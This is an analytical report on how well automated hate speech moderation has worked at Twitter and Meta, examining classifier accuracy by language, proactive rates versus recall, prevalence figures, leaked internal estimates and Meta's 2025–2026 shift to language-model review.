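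| Language | Hateful tweets in a random 30,000 | Agreement between people | Average precision of best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The three lowest scores are all for non-European languages, as the shortage of training data would suggest. But English has the most data and ranks only fifth. The software did worst on Turkish, even though the people labelling Turkish tweets agreed with each other most, so ambiguity can't explain much of that failure. The counts of hateful tweets are small, so the exact order may not mean much.

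Some of the false alarms were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. GPT-5.1, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2025, caught most of the hateful tweets but also flagged a large number of harmless ones. It received only a short definition of hate speech and the text of one tweet at a time. Without the surrounding conversation or information about the author, a person would also find some tweets hard to judge. Newer models with more context may well do better.

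The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so people could find a lot of the hate speech by reading a small share of all tweets. The researchers simulated this kind of review with Twitter's reported staffing and estimated that it would prevent about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. It would prevent almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Spanish had one of the better classifiers, so the problem there was too few reviewers. The researchers also estimated that preventing 80% of the engagement in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

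The authors expect similar results for written posts on Facebook. That seems reasonable for the ranking, but Facebook has its own classifiers and reviewers, and the study didn't cover images or video.

### Covering a language and judging it

Meta (2026) announced in March that its newer AI systems could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It said they could also adapt to cultural nuance, including regional code words, slang and the meanings of emoji.

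This claim is about coverage, meaning that a system can take in a post in a given language and return a decision. To show that the decisions are right, Meta would need to have native speakers label a sample of posts in each language, then publish how often the system agreed with them. Its announcement gave no accuracy figures by language, and the early tests it described were about scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and hijacked accounts, not hate speech.

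The 98% is also a share of people, not languages, so someone who posts in a small minority language but also speaks Burmese would presumably count as covered, even if the system couldn't interpret their posts.

Still, the wider language coverage is probably an improvement. Large language models learn from far more text than the older classifiers did, and a system that can read a language has an advantage over one that can't. But the Twitter results show that this isn't enough, since GPT-5.1 could read all eight languages and still flagged far too much.

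In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up. Their account, relayed in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), includes no error rates, so it can't show how common the mistakes are. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers. Both accounts could be true, because if most of the tested posts were in English and other big languages, the average could improve while decisions in Burmese got worse.

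## How well have the systems performed?

Facebook's first enforcement figures, published in May 2018, showed that its software was weak on hate speech. The company had removed 2.5 million pieces of it in the first quarter, but the software had flagged only 38% of those before users did, compared with 96% for nudity and 86% for graphic violence. In *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time*, Rosen (2018) admitted that the technology "still doesn't work that well" and wrote that AI was years away from being effective for most bad content because context is so important.

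### From 24% to 97%

The proactive rate rose fast after that. Facebook's *Hate Speech* (2020), a timeline of the company's policies and results, puts it at 23.6% for the last quarter of 2017, 51.9% for the third quarter of 2018, 80.6% a year later and 94.7% a year after that. By the end of 2020 it was 97%. Facebook (2021) described this pace of improvement as rarely seen in technology on such a scale.

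The proactive rate can rise because the software finds more posts, or because the company acts on fewer of the posts that users report. Facebook's totals show which happened. Facebook removed 1.6 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2017 and acted on 22.1 million in the third quarter of 2020, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020). Multiplying each total by its proactive rate gives a rough count of the posts the software found before users reported them.

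| Quarter | Total | Found first by Facebook | Reported first by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2017 | 1.6 million | 0.38 million | 1.22 million |
| January–March 2018 | 2.5 million | 0.95 million | 1.55 million |
| July–September 2020 | 22.1 million | 20.93 million | 1.17 million |

Users' reports led to about as many removals in 2020 as in 2017, while the number of posts Facebook found before users reported them grew about 55-fold. The software had clearly become much more productive, but some of the growth had other causes. Facebook extended its rules in August 2020 to blackface and certain stereotypes about Jewish people. The 2020 total also includes posts that the company covered rather than removed, since it defines both as "taking action", as Global News pointed out.

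Finding 20.9 million hateful posts is a good result if users published 25 million and a bad one if they published 500 million. Facebook's enforcement reports did not include an estimate of that total.

### The leaked estimates

Facebook's staff had made such estimates, and some became public in 2021 through Haugen's disclosures to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Kissane quotes several of the internal documents in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*. In one, staff estimated that Facebook deleted less than 5% of hate speech, called this optimistic, and said earlier, more rigorous attempts had come closer to 3%. The share for posts inciting violence was about 0.6%. In another, staff wrote that the company acted on about 2% of hate speech and would find it very difficult to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. A study of Afghanistan put the share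 at 0.23%.

These are excerpts, and Haugen's lawyers had chosen documents that contradicted Facebook's public statements. Kissane acknowledges that much context is missing, presumably including dissenting views inside the company. But the global estimates are similar, and in all of them Facebook was catching less than a tenth of the hate speech on its site.

These figures may not all measure the same thing. The document with the 5% estimate refers to hate speech "posted to Facebook", which suggests a share of posts. The Wall Street Journal also reported 3–5% in October 2021, but OODA Loop, a news site that summarised the article, described this as a share of *views* of hate speech. ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* described the Journal's finding as a low-single-digit percentage of rule-breaking posts.

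The two measures can differ widely, because one popular post may get more views than thousands of obscure ones. Counting views can also understate the software's performance, because a post that Facebook blocks at upload gets no views and so adds nothing to the share the company removed. The estimates that count posts don't have this problem, and they are the better guide to recall.

Recall this low is compatible with the 94% proactive rate that Facebook announced in November 2020. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 50 posts as hate speech, 47 of them before anyone reports them. The proactive rate is 47 out of 50, or 94%. Recall is at most 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, and lower if any of the 50 were harmless. If Facebook stopped acting on users' reports, it would remove only 47 posts, and its proactive rate would rise to 100%.

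Recall was low partly because Facebook chose to require high precision before letting software delete posts automatically. One of the leaked memos described the usual method as paying people to label 100,000 items, training a classifier on them, and letting it delete posts automatically at 95% precision. The memo's author thought this was "never going to make much of a dent". The 3–5% figure therefore reflects both how good the software was and how cautiously the company used it.

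The Journal's examples suggest that the software also often performed poorly. According to ITPro, it had trouble recognising racist rants and videos of shootings filmed from the gunman's point of view, and it confused cockfights with car crashes. The Journal also reported that human reviewers cost $2 million a week in 2019 and that Facebook had turned to AI partly to save money. Facebook's reply did not address the point about costs.

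### What prevalence adds

Rosen replied within hours of the Journal's article. He denied that Facebook had misrepresented its progress and said that critics were looking at the wrong number. The prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in nine months, to about 0.05% of content views. He attributed a significant part of the drop to better AI, but conceded that the proactive rate, by then above 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

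Facebook first published the prevalence of hate speech in November 2020, putting it at 0.10–0.11%. It fell to 0.07–0.08% the following quarter, according to Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021).

The fall in prevalence is compatible with the leaked estimates because Facebook can show a post to fewer people without removing it. Suppose the 1,000 hateful posts in the example get 10,000 of the site's 10 million views, a prevalence of 0.1%. Facebook still removes only 50 of them but starts pushing the others down users' feeds, which cuts the hateful posts' total views to 5,000 and halves prevalence to 0.05%. Recall is still at most 5%, and the proactive rate is still 94%.

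Rosen had a fair point. If the aim is to protect people from seeing hate speech, demoting a post achieves part of what removing it would, and a count of removals doesn't include that benefit. Prevalence is then more useful than the proactive rate. It is much less useful to someone whose neighbours are calling for his death in a small local group, where the post may get only a few hundred views.

The first published figure was a small percentage, but the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights group, calculated from it that users might be seeing hate speech as many as 10 billion times a week. Facebook told Fortune (2020) that people shouldn't use the published figure to make assumptions about the average user's experience. That is reasonable, since some users see far more hate speech than others, but it also makes the average less reassuring.

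Measured prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the sampled posts. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. AI may well make the labels more consistent. But if Meta uses similar models to find hate speech and to measure it, both could miss the same posts, and the reported prevalence would be too low.

Most of all, prevalence depends on the rules. A post counts only if it breaks them, and in January 2025 Meta changed them.

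### The change of January 2025

Meta made two changes that affect the hate speech figures. It rewrote its rules to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people it had previously banned, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). It also stopped using software to search for most kinds of hateful content, and now relies mainly on users to report them. It still searches proactively for what it considers the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and scams.

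Facebook's removals of hate speech fell from 5.8 million pieces in the last quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.2 million in the third. That was fewer than the 1.6 million it removed in late 2017, when its technology found less than a quarter of what it took down.

In July 2026 an Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, what could plausibly explain the 79% drop. "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate," he replied, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. He defended the new approach as less prone to wrongful removals. Jewish users had told him that Facebook was taking down their posts against antisemitism. He agreed that some hateful posts might now stay up because nobody reports them, and said Meta was monitoring this carefully.

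The policy changes probably contributed substantially to the drop. Under narrower rules, fewer posts count as violations, and software that isn't set to detect hate speech won't find much of it. But Good's answer leaves open how much each change contributed, and whether people posted more or less hate speech in the meantime.

This makes figures from before and after January 2025 very hard to compare. A lower proactive rate would now mostly reflect Meta's decision to wait for reports rather than a decline in the software. Prevalence could stay level while users saw more of the posts that Meta used to ban, because those posts no longer count.

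In June 2026, a company spokesman said that prevalence had stayed level. He was responding to a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. The centre analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, posted in the six months before and the six months after the change. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the centre found violent threats had quadrupled and harassment had more than doubled.

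Meta's answer doesn't really address this finding. Comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what Facebook's users see, and Meta has a separate policy for threats, so these comments needn't affect the prevalence of hateful conduct. But one weakness of the study is that its second period coincided with the start of Donald Trump's second term, which could have made people angrier at Congress whatever Meta did.

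Moderation that relies on reports also requires the platform to act on them. In Myanmar, Facebook removed only three of the 100 posts that Human Rights Myanmar's researchers reported. In 2026, the ADL found that Meta failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content that ADL researchers reported on Instagram, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covering the first half of 2026, shows that prevalence held steady except for nudity and graphic violence, so the prevalence of hateful conduct presumably changed little. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement. This is encouraging, but the fall came just as Meta was changing how it measures prevalence, and in 2018 Meta was already detecting nudity much better than hate speech.

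### Less than 0.1%

Meta justifies the new approach by saying it makes fewer mistakes. The company said mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half by the first quarter of 2025, and by more than 75% by August, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Some of that improvement comes simply from removing fewer posts. A company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many wrongful removals, even if its judgment is no better. Facebook's spam removals, which far outnumber its hate speech removals, fell from 730 million to 366 million worldwide in the same quarter that its mistakes in the United States fell by half.

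In December 2025 Meta published a more striking number. Of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter, it had removed less than 0.1% incorrectly, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). This sounds like an error rate of one in a thousand, but the base is everything people posted, including all the holiday photos that no system would ever think of removing. If the total was 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals in three months, or more than two million a day. (The true number could be a good deal lower, since Meta gave only an upper limit.)

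The 0.1% figure also doesn't measure how often removals are wrong. If Meta had removed 380 million of the 200 billion items and half of those removals had been mistakes, the 190 million wrongful removals would still be less than 0.1% of all items.

Alongside the 0.1% figure, Meta published precision, the share of removals that were correct. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. By mid-2026 precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These numbers are much more informative than the 0.1%, and Meta deserves some credit for releasing them even though they make it look worse.

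These overall precision figures are still of little use for judging hate speech moderation. In early 2025 Facebook removed more than 100 pieces of spam for every piece of hate speech it acted on. If the average includes spam, as the phrase "all removals" suggests, every hate speech removal could be wrong and overall precision would fall by less than one percentage point.

Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". The company reported that its rate of mistakes otherwise stayed consistent.

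### Handing review to language models

By early 2025, Meta was using large language models in moderation. It used them to remove posts from the review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules, and said that the models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to Engadget. Later that year, the models outperformed both reviewers and the older software in a test on accounts impersonating celebrities.

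In its March 2026 announcement, Meta promised to extend such systems across its apps over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed existing methods, and to rely less on outside contractors. Meta reported that, early on, the new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught and reduced user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. It said they also detected a hijacked account from the combination of a new location, a changed password and profile edits, and identified a fake sporting goods shop. In broader testing, according to Meta, the same AI reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

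Most of these tasks are unlike judging hate speech. A scammer leaves evidence such as a suspicious web address or an impossibly low price, but a hateful post may contain nothing unusual except its meaning. The most relevant test was on adult sexual solicitation, where people often use coded language. The systems caught twice as much of it as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Improving on both measures is impressive and makes similar progress on hate speech more plausible, though Meta reported no test of that.

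Meta then replaced reviewers faster than "the next few years" had suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that AI was already handling half of Meta's content review and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, took this to mean that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads. The target may be narrower, since The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relays the same report, limits it to specific content formats. In either version, the share of review handled by AI is not a measure of how well it does the work.

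Meta was cutting its own staff at the same time. It spent $1.18 billion on severance for job cuts in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta reports higher Q2 revenue, lower net income* (2026), though the cuts went well beyond moderation.

By November, employees were telling the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were running moderation. Accounts of the Guardian article differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams were left with two-thirds or even half of their former staff, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some lost half or two-thirds. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem before discovering that they no longer existed. Employees also said that users now found it harder to get wrongful removals corrected, even when they knew someone at Meta.

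Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase fits what the employees described, but it is weak evidence about the AI. The group may have become better at hearing about takedowns, and some of the takedowns may have been allowed under Meta's rules.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, so their importance depends on how well the reviewers did. If the reviewers were wrong in 10% of cases, the systems would be wrong in 8.7%. If the reviewers found 500 of 1,000 violations, the systems would find 550, but if the reviewers found only 50, the systems would find 55.

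Meta's statement included neither of those starting points. It also left out how many posts the tests covered, which rules and languages they included, who decided the right answers when the software and the reviewers disagreed, and any separate result for hate speech. It didn't specify whether the reviewers had enough time and context to do the job well, which matters because software can outperform a tired contractor with a few seconds per post much more easily than a specialist who knows the country.
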